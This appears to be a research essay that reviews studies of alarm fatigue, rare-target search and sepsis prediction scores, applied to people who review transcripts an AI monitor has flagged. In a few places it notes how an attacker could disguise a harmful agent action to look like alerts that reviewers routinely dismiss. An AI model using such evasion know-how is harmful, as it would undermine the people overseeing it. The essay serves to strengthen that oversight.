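Many reviewers never see a score, only an alert when an item crosses the threshold. Alarm researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work when none sounds. In Meyer's theory, from the early 2000s, compliance should depend only on precision, the share of alarms that are true, and reliance only on how often silence is correct. The earlier monitor flagged 50,900 of 1,000,000 transcripts, and only 1.9% of those alerts were true, so its reviewers would have good reason to doubt an alert. They would have little reason to doubt its silence, which was correct for 99.995% of the transcripts it didn't flag.

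### False alarms and misses in the same task

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) reports an experiment with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge for system failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read and required mental arithmetic. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. Three of the four groups had an automated aid that spoke when it detected a failure. The researchers told these students whether their aid was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials.

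| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Time to report a failure | Sensitivity (d′) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms had lower sensitivity, meaning they were worse at distinguishing failures from normal readings, than students with no aid. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. They took 1.69 seconds to agree with a true alarm, compared with 0.37 seconds for the group whose aid missed failures. That group kept watching the gauge and caught 95% of the failures its aid missed.

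False alarms seemed to reduce reliance too. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alarm. Yet even before any alarm, they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people stop trusting the aid altogether. But this aid gave an alarm in 72 of 80 trials, and 32 of those alarms were false, so students may have been checking the gauge early to help them judge an alarm that was very likely to come. Reviewers have much less reason to check early when a monitor flags only 5% of transcripts.

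*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reported four experiments with 256 people and found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance. But the experiments varied precision by changing how often faults occurred. When a larger share of alarms were false, silence was also more trustworthy, which could have hidden the effect.

### Answering only some of the alarms

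People who can't tell true alarms from false ones often answer only some of them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding main task interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered nearly all or nearly none.

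To see what matching costs, let $q$ be the precision, $k$ the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, and $m$ the share of alarms a person answers. If the person picks those alarms without any clue to which are true, the expected loss per alarm is

$$m(1-q) + (1-m)\,q\,k$$

The loss is a straight line in $m$, so it is lowest at one end. The best policy is to answer every alarm if $qk > 1-q$ and none if $qk < 1-q$. The table shows the losses, measured in false alarms, for 100 alarms of which 25 are true.

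| Policy | A miss is as bad as 1 false alarm | A miss is as bad as 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer all | 75 | 75 |
| Answer none | 25 | 500 |
| Answer 25% | 37.5 | 394 |

In this example, if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, matching does more than five times as much harm as answering every alarm. Matching also finds a smaller share of the true alarms as precision falls. A team that matched the 1.9% precision of the earlier monitor would open about 950 of its 50,900 alerts and find about 18 of the 950 harmful transcripts.

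The all-or-none rule applies only to alarms that look alike and have equal stakes, so a reviewer who has time for only a quarter of the alerts and picks the ones about deleted databases isn't matching.

Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, found that people still matched when money was at stake and there was no pattern to exploit, so a lack of incentives and a search for patterns don't fully explain the habit. Many of them rated the all-or-none strategy as better once someone described it. This suggests that an easy remedy for a review team is to state the policy and the reason for it.

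Averages can also make matching look more common than it is. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm for faulty products. They knew the alarm's precision, which ranged from 10% to 90% between groups, but could not check whether a given alarm was true. The average response rate rose with precision, much as it would if the students were matching. But 35 of the 56 students either answered at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%. Among students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them, 3 answered nearly all and 16 did something in between. A team that answers half its alerts may therefore consist of some reviewers who open everything and others who open almost nothing, and an overseer would have to look at individual records to find out.

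Ignoring most alarms was sensible in this experiment when precision was low, because the payment scheme penalized missing an event and responding to a false alarm equally. Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to respond to every alarm in settings where misses are much worse and nobody can check an alarm.

### When people can check

Reviewers of agent transcripts can usually check an alarm by opening the transcript. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 80 students could check any alarm, which took about eight seconds and always showed whether the alarm was true. The "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore alarms after too many false ones, almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, most students checked nearly every alarm. The students' final responses to those alarms were 98% correct, compared with 82% when 70% of alarms were true and students more often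 acted without checking.

The checking took time from the students' other task, ordering chemicals. Where at most half the alarms were true, they completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Lengthening each check to about 14 seconds made little difference, but when a third task was added, students in the 10% precision group now ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90%. This is a reason to keep a review team's other duties light as well as to make transcripts quick to open. The results may be optimistic for such a team, though, because a check can miss a disguised attack and the lowest precision tested was still five times that of the earlier monitor.

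Asking reviewers whether they trust the monitor is a poor substitute for recording what they do. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 experiment with an automated adviser, found a correlation of 0.45 between stated trust and how often people followed the advice, so stated trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation. Participants followed the adviser on 68% of the trials where it was wrong. More reliable warnings don't always change behaviour. In one of the 2026 driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

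### Air traffic controllers and the cry-wolf debate

Short sessions with students can't show what months of false alarms do to someone. Dixon and colleagues' measured trials took 40 minutes, and each block of Manzey and colleagues' first experiment took about 13 minutes. Mistakes cost the students a little money, whereas professionals may fear for other people's lives or their own jobs. Professionals also have years of practice at the underlying task, which could make them more resistant to false alarms or more used to dismissing them.

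Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in working air traffic controllers. They analysed flight tracks around 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

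This last finding suggests that the effect was absent because the controllers were already watching the aircraft and could judge the situation without the alert. That fits the experiments in which students could check. But a reviewer who sees a transcript only after the monitor flags it cannot act before the flag.

The alerts were also fairly precise, with 42% true at the worst centre. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study by Getty and others in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and slowed down at 25%. Precision in the air traffic study may therefore never have been low enough to affect responses, but a safety monitor with 1.9% precision is far below the level at which people slowed down.

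Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated a higher share of nuisance alerts, 62%, for the same kind of alert. But their estimate relied partly on whether controllers responded, so it might count some valid alerts as nuisances because controllers ignored them. Wickens and colleagues compared the alerts with the aircraft's actual paths, which is a better way to look for a cry-wolf effect. Their result is good evidence that frequent false alarms don't always make experts careless. Hospital staff are a harder test because they face far more alarms.

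### Missing what is rare

A reviewer can also open every alert and still overlook the harm. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task, in which the miss rate rose from 7% when half the images contained a target to 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a similar pattern for particular kinds of target in data from a game. Players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

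Training doesn't remove the effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite studies in which radiologists and airport security officers showed much the same pattern as novices. Caruso and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to a change of criterion (people demand more evidence before reporting a target) rather than to a reduced ability to see it.

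Demanding more evidence when targets are rare can be rational. The standard model assumes that evidence for targets and non-targets follows two bell curves of equal width. Under this model, if half the images contain targets and both kinds of error are equally bad, a searcher with a sensitivity of 2.5 who uses the best criterion misses about 11% of targets. If only 1% of images contain targets, a searcher who only wants to minimize errors should miss about 72%. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is the same as in the first case, and the miss rate should still be 11%. The low-prevalence effect is harmful because searchers adapt to rarity more than the seriousness of a miss justifies.

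The relevant rate for a reviewer is the share of harmful items in their queue, not in all traffic. Of the transcripts the earlier monitor flagged, 1.9% were harmful, compared with 0.005% of those it passed, so people who audit passed transcripts are probably the most likely to miss harm.

The effect looks less inevitable because feedback seems to drive much of it. In a study of blood-cell images that Caruso and colleagues describe, rarity made both novices and experts more reluctant to report a target when they learned the correct answer after each image. Without feedback, their willingness to report one did not change significantly. In some other tasks where people classify one item at a time without feedback, they start counting borderline cases as targets when targets become rare. A content moderator who seldom learns the right answer might therefore begin to flag harmless posts when harmful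 ones become rare, but none of these experiments tested content moderators or reviewers of AI transcripts.

Many misses also happen because people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), letting searchers correct their last response reduced these misses. A button that reopens the previous transcript would give overseers the same chance and would be easy to add.

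Automated cues can help people find rare targets but can also cause other misses. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed far fewer tumours when the software had marked the right place, but they relied on the marks too much. A monitor that highlights one suspicious step in a transcript could similarly draw attention away from another.

### Inserting known harmful cases

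Since rarity causes some of the misses, an overseer could add known attacks to the queue so that harmful cases are less rare. Airports already do something similar, mainly to train screeners and measure their performance. Their software inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags, and a message afterwards identifies the image as fake.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding cases with known answers improves detection of real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. A block had 250 real displays, 10% of them with a T, and students got no feedback on these. Adding 50 displays with known answers and feedback raised the share of real targets that students found. This happened both when the added displays came in one batch and when they were scattered through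 the block as "probes" that all contained a T. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

The benefit depended on what the probes contained. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every probe contained the same letter, detection of that letter improved most, while detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that this happened because people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often in probes. If an overseer inserts only last year's attacks, reviewers may get better at finding those without getting better at finding attacks disguised in a new way.

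Probes could improve detection without feedback. In the fourth experiment, detection of the letter used in 80% of probes rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, averaged over groups with and without feedback. Detection of the less frequent letter improved only in the group that received feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common, but still recommend feedback so that people notice the targets they missed.

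A review team would struggle to insert cases at the same rate. The probes in the first experiment raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a queue where 1.9% of alerts are true, the team would have to add about 308 known attacks to every 1,000 alerts, and reviewers would spend almost a quarter of their time on tests. A smaller number might help, but these experiments don't show how much.

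Results from other tasks are less encouraging. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues may have avoided the extra false alarms because a T, unlike a suspicious command, is hard to mistake for anything else. The 2016 study *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

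Inserted cases measure how well reviewers detect attacks, even if they don't improve detection. A reviewer who misses 30 of 100 known attacks probably misses at least as large a share of similar real ones, and the overseer can adjust audit results for this. The test cases have to look like ordinary traffic, since reviewers who recognise them will seem more careful than they are. They also need to include attacks disguised in recent and varied ways, or the measured miss rate will understate how often reviewers miss the attacks that matter most.

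## Hospital observations of alarm fatigue

Intensive care nurses work among alarms for whole shifts and often for years. A bedside monitor measures a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm when a measurement stays above or below a set limit for a few seconds. In one Dutch intensive care unit for newborns, the monitor averaged blood oxygen over 10 seconds and raised a critical alarm if the average stayed below 80% for another 10 seconds (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017, *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*). Monitors also raise alarms for dangerous heart rhythms, which software recognises from the electrocardiogram (ECG), and for technical faults such as a loose sensor.

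A fixed alarm limit does not adjust to what is normal for a particular patient. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 461 patients in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of about 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's default limit was 130. This patient's monitor raised 15,433 alarms for the high rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, averaging 211 alarms an hour for six days.

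Across the five units, monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

### False alarms and true alarms that need no action

An alarm is false if the patient isn't in the state it indicates. For example, brushing one's teeth can disturb the ECG enough to look like a lethal heart rhythm. Other alarms are true but need no action, such as one that sounds when a baby's oxygen level dips and recovers within seconds.

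Four nurse researchers on Drew's team checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. They could see seven ECG channels, while the bedside screen showed two. Sometimes movement distorted every channel but one, and the clean channel often wasn't on the screen, so a nurse relying on the screen would probably have believed the alarm. Reviewers of agent transcripts could also believe a false alarm if their software shows only the step the monitor flagged.

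One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in six of the seven channels, produced 45% of the alarms in this sample. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

The table breaks down the alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Treatment guidelines don't call for drugs to correct the rhythm when an episode lasts less than 30 seconds.

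| Ventricular tachycardia alarms | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False | 3,352 | 86.8% |
| Unclear | 7 | 0.2% |
| True, but one patient's implanted device ended the episode | 334 | 8.7% |
| True, but shorter than 30 seconds | 156 | 4.0% |
| True and at least 30 seconds long | 12 | 0.3% |

Of these alarms, 87% were false, and more than 99% needed no treatment from staff. The 12 that did need treatment came from six patients, five of whom died. Drew and colleagues examined only the alarms, so their counts don't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

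People often say that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are useless. That range usually combines false alarms with true ones that needed no action, but some papers call all of them false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, for instance, puts the share of "false alarms" at 86% to 99.5%. Studies that count the two kinds separately can find a much lower share of false alarms. In one children's intensive care unit, 68% of alarms were false, staff had set off another 26% while handling patients or equipment, and 5% led to a change in treatment, according to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which only 15.3% were false.

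Nearly all of the 11,745 alarms in a video study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia were valid, but only 50 were critical, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). Better sensors would have removed hardly any of the useless alarms there because the measurements were already right, although they would have removed many in San Francisco. An AI monitor can also raise valid but useless alarms, such as when it correctly detects that an agent has opened a password file that the user had asked the agent to open.

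Definitions of a useful alarm also vary between hospitals.

| Setting | What made an alarm count as useful | Share that counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult intensive care, San Francisco | Ventricular tachycardia for at least 30 seconds | 0.3% of alarms for that rhythm |
| Children's intensive care | It led to a change in treatment | 5% |
| Adult intensive care, a 2010 study | It revealed a technical problem or led to a decision about diagnosis or treatment | 15% |
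| Newborn intensive care, Netherlands | A nurse entered the room within 90 seconds | 26% of alarms when no nurse was there |

The Dutch definition can't reveal neglect, because it would count an alarm that nurses wrongly ignored as irrelevant. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) found that the share of alarms needing attention or treatment ranged from under 1% to 36%. Its discussion section gives the share needing no action as 74% to 99%, but the 36% figure, from an adult ward, implies that this range should start at 64%.

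Excluding some alarms can change the count as much as the definition does. *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (Diekmann, Fernandes and Oliveira, 2026) reports only 35 alarms in 44 hours of watching bedside monitors in São Paulo. That is about 19 a day per monitor, a tenth of the San Francisco figure. Staff adjusted the limits for each patient daily, which may have prevented many alarms. But the researchers also excluded alarms set off by bathing or moving a patient, and the units routinely silenced breathing-rate alarms.

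### Where the figure of 566 deaths comes from

Counting useless alarms doesn't show whether they harmed anyone. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose heart stopped in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. A case like this shows that missed alarms can be fatal, but not how often they are.

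Papers often cite a larger number, 566 alarm-related deaths. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) attributes this figure to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without giving a period. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, traces it to reports in the FDA's medical device database from January 2005 to June 2010. It adds that experts think the true number is higher.

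ECRI, a non-profit organisation that studies medical safety, found 216 reports from manufacturers about deaths related to monitor alarms over the same five and a half years, according to the trade magazine MD+DI (2012). This is less than half the other count, possibly because it covers only monitors and only manufacturers' reports. Hospitals can also report to the database, so a single death could appear more than once.

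The result also depends on how analysts search the reports and who reads them. In *Physiologic Alarm Management* (Lacker, 2011), a keyword search of Pennsylvania's incident reports from June 2004 to December 2010 found 187 that mentioned a death. Analysts at the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority linked only 35 of these to the management of alarms, so counting all 187 would have overstated the number more than fivefold.

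None of these figures is a rate. To calculate one, researchers would need the number of monitored patients, or the number of emergencies in which an alarm sounded, including those where staff responded in time. They would also need to know what share of deaths hospitals report. If reports doubled, the cause could be more missed alarms, more monitored patients or more willingness to report. "Alarm-related" deaths can also result from a wrongly set limit or a loose sensor rather than from alarm fatigue.

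### What nurses did when an alarm sounded

Joshi and colleagues put cameras in the rooms of ten newborns for a total of 2,369 hours and recorded 5,451 critical alarms. A nurse was already in the room for about a third of these alarms. When no nurse was there, one came within 90 seconds for 26% of alarms, typically after 55 seconds.

Most of the alarms ended long before a nurse could have arrived, so responding to only a quarter of the critical ones does not necessarily show neglect. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds and the median slow-heartbeat alarm 6. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* similarly reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. The Dutch nurses also received critical alarms on handheld devices and could look up the baby's readings from outside the room. If a nurse checked the readings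 and decided not to go in, the cameras would have recorded no response.

Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the nurses' odds of responding were 47% higher for slow-heartbeat alarms and 65% lower for ventilator alarms. The odds also rose by 15% for every additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. The baby's condition mattered too. The study's figures for individual babies imply that nurses came to about 48% of alarms for a baby with a bloodstream infection, but only 17% for the baby with the most alarms, who had chronic lung disease. The number of alarms alone doesn't explain this difference, since nurses came to about 28% of alarms for the baby with the second most and only 10% for the baby with the fewest.

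The study covered only ten babies, so it is weak evidence against fatigue. The researchers didn't test whether nurses slowed down after a run of useless alarms, or report what happened to babies whose alarms no one answered. But the pattern looks more like nurses ranking alarms than general inattention.

The Philadelphia study supports the same conclusion. HealthDay reports that nurses responded to the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average, while the median for all alarms was 10.4 minutes. Nurses must often have recognized which alarms mattered or been nearby when they sounded. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that they also responded faster when they had only one patient, early in a shift, and after an earlier alarm that had needed action. The slower responses late in a shift suggest tiredness, though not necessarily from alarms. Responding faster after a real emergency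 is consistent with nurses learning from experience.

### Fatigue or a sensible ranking?

The 2016 review found only two studies that compared nurses' exposure to alarms with their response times. In one, by Christopher Bonafide and colleagues, nurses at a children's hospital responded more slowly when there had been more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. This is the usual evidence for alarm fatigue, but a well-rested nurse could behave the same way. About 13% of alarms in that hospital's intensive care unit needed action. Suppose a nurse expects one in eight of a patient's alarms to need action, and is about as sure of this as if they had seen eight alarms and one had needed it. After 20 more alarms that needed no action, a reasonable estimate would be 1 in 28, or 3.6%. The nurse would then have good reason to finish another task before responding.

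In the other study, on an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms, 45.4 seconds to reach those with the fewest, and 42.3 seconds to reach those in between. The study found no link between exposure to false alarms and response time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that false alarms were fatiguing the nurses.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. The data provide a rough test of whether nurses are simply tired of alarms, which should slow their response to all of them, or are ranking them, which should slow their response mainly to alarms that seldom matter. Staff typically confirmed severe alarms in 11 seconds and milder ones in 132. An additional 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of about 0.8 seconds for severe alarms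 and 21 seconds for milder ones.

Responses slowed by about 7% for severe alarms and 16% for milder ones, though the estimate for severe alarms was imprecise. In absolute terms the slowdown was about 27 times as large for milder alarms, which seems to favour ranking, but responses to those alarms took much longer to begin with. The equipment may also explain some of the gap, because a severe alarm keeps sounding until someone confirms it at the bedside, while a milder one stops if the patient recovers. The paper's totals for the two kinds may also be swapped, since it lists more hypoxia alarms, which it classes as milder, than milder alarms in total.

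Nurses describe both behaviours. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one said that "your threshold for alarms increases" over time. Another said that if an alarm had been sounding continuously for a patient who had been there for days, they would silence it without checking. Silencing the current alarm may be sensible, but it can hide the next one. One nurse recalled a colleague who missed a sudden drop in a patient's blood pressure because the blood pressure alarm had been off.

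Even a good ranking of alarms doesn't justify ignoring the ones at the bottom. In Philadelphia, about one alarm in 235 was critical. By the earlier rule for action thresholds, ignoring an average alarm makes sense only if missing a critical one is less than about 234 times as bad as an unnecessary check. In São Paulo, staff left three of 49 alarms unanswered for five minutes or more. After one, a nurse adjusted the patient's medication, and after another, a nurse called in a physiotherapist, so at least two of the three seem to have needed attention.

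If reviewers of AI transcripts are worn out, sending them fewer alerts should help even if the share of true ones stays the same. If they are instead ranking alerts by what past ones turned out to mean, they will keep skipping the same kinds until more of those are true. Ranking is also riskier for people reviewing AI transcripts than for nurses, because an attacker can study which alerts reviewers dismiss and make an attack look like the behavior that triggers them, while a patient's illness doesn't adapt to what nurses ignore.

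### Why observation can't settle the cause

Busy units have more alarms and slower responses, whether or not one causes the other. Suppose nurses take 30 seconds to respond on quiet shifts with 10 alarms an hour and 60 seconds on busy shifts with 30, and they are slower only because they are occupied with other patients. A researcher comparing the shifts would find that each additional alarm an hour is associated with a response 1.5 seconds slower, even though the alarms have no effect on response time.

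Nursing care itself can create this link. Handling a baby often sets off alarms, and a nurse who is doing so can't easily leave to answer another baby's. Slow responses can also cause more alarms, because the Dutch monitors repeated an alarm if the problem lasted 45 seconds and no nurse had silenced or paused the alarm.

Other factors can hide fatigue. The sickest patients may have more alarms and also get faster attention. In the Swedish departments, staffing and alarms rose and fell together, so extra staff may have offset some of the slowing that alarms caused. Researchers can adjust for staffing and severity if these were recorded, but monitor logs rarely include a nurse's impression that a patient is getting worse.

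Random assignment avoids these problems. Shanmugham and colleagues used it in a simulator study, where 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after three mannequins, one of which was connected to a monitor. Half the participants faced 18 alarms, eight of which needed action. The other half faced 11, because the researchers had removed seven that needed no action. The first group answered 69% of its alarms and the second answered 87%. The second group also rated its workload lower.

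This looks like evidence that useless alarms reduce people's attention, but the change in the mix of alarms could produce the same result. Someone who answered all eight actionable alarms and half of the rest would score 72% in the first group and 86% in the second, without being any more attentive. Participants in the second group also mishandled fewer of the alarms they answered (2.6% instead of 9.5%), which the change in mix would explain only if the removed alarms were also the confusing ones. A clearer test would compare how often and how quickly each group answered the eight actionable alarms.

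## Hospital attempts to reduce alarms, and sepsis prediction scores

Hospitals have tried to reduce alarms by changing limits, adding delays, switching off whole types of alarm and training staff. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot in a 20-bed American intensive care unit for transplant and heart patients. The unit changed the default settings for 17 parameters on its monitors and retrained its 39 nurses one by one. Daily alarms per patient fell by about a third, from 87.9 in the ten weeks before the change to 59.2 in the ten weeks after. The total number of alarms fell by only 24%, because the unit cared for more patients in the second period.

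The monitors' logs show where the reduction came from.

| Alarms per patient per day | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine heart-signal alarms that the unit switched off | 29.9 | 3.5 |
| Arterial blood pressure | 38.1 | 33.7 |
| Blood oxygen, now averaged over 10 seconds | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Extra heartbeats per minute, with a stricter limit | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| All others | 5.9 | 5.6 |

Switching off the nine alarms accounts for 92% of the fall. Some of them duplicated other alarms. For example, the monitors still had an alarm for irregular heart rate, so the unit switched off a separate one for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. Averaging the oxygen readings should have filtered out brief dips, but oxygen alarms were as frequent as before.

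The nurses barely noticed an improvement. Of the 24 surveyed both before and after, no more than six changed their answer to any question about alarms, and half wanted more training. Sowan and colleagues did not measure how nurses responded to alarms or what happened to patients, so the pilot can't show whether the quieter unit was safer. The unit had also moved to a new building with new monitors just before the first ten weeks, so some of the fall in alarms may have come from nurses getting used to the equipment. Many nurses still had gaps in their knowledge of these monitors. *Nurse Competence on Physiologic Monitors Use* (Sowan, Vera and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 30 intensive care nurses, six of whom were not confident about adapting the default settings to a patient.

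Longer training may do more. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021) watched nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after six workshop sessions. The sessions covered preparing skin for electrodes, setting alarm limits and using delays. Alarms fell from 694 to 522, and false alarms fell by 54%. The share of alarms that got an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

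However, the number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245, so the share rose only because there were fewer alarms. True alarms almost doubled, from 142 to 267. Better electrodes wouldn't cause that, so the patients may have been sicker in the second period, or nurses may have tightened some limits. Comparing one unit before and after training can't separate the effect of the workshops from a change in the patients. The researchers did not report patient outcomes.

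Simple technical changes can greatly reduce the number of alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which a delay before notifying staff reduced false alarms by 25% to 67%. Yousefinya and colleagues describe a study of two hospital units, one of them for heart patients, where replacing electrodes daily reduced alarms per bed by almost half, while the number of critical alarms stayed the same. Counting critical alarms separately is useful because a change that removes only useless alarms should not reduce the number of critical ones.

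Software can also estimate which alarms are false. The algorithm in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* gives equal weight to four signs: the sensor's battery, how long ago staff changed the electrodes, whether the patient has moved around, and whether the patient has shifted in bed. It can show nurses the resulting "false alarm probability". The developers tested it only in a simulation with four patients and chose the weights without fitting them to real alarms, so a nurse who saw a label of 75% couldn't know whether three-quarters of such alarms were really false.

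### From a sepsis score to an alert

Sepsis prediction is the clinical case most similar to acting on an AI monitor's score. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. Epic Systems makes the record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes from the data in a patient's record. The hospital chooses a threshold, and staff get an alert when the score reaches it.

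In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63, and the model was poorly calibrated. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

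Sepsis occurred in about 12% of the stays with an alert and 5.4% of those without one. By the earlier test for whether a score is worth following, following these alerts is better than evaluating everyone or no one only if missing a case of sepsis is between about 7 and 17 times as bad as an unnecessary evaluation. Doctors had also noticed many of the cases themselves. The model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 stays to find one such patient.

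Epic's figures were higher partly because its developers used a different definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers identified cases from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor already suspected.

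A later study of 77,000 adults at the same university measured this effect. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that the sepsis model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole stay. That fell to 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, with only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Developers of AI monitors could make the same mistake by testing on complete transcripts. If a transcript includes the monitored model's refusal or a user's complaint, the monitor may give a high score because of that reaction and not because it detected the harm itself.

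Michigan was not unusual. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of the model and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. The model did worse at the hospitals that most need a good warning. According to Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, these were hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

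### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. For each system, they found the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

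| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Precision | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But all four hospital systems had tuned it on their own patients, and their thresholds still ranged from 14 to 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

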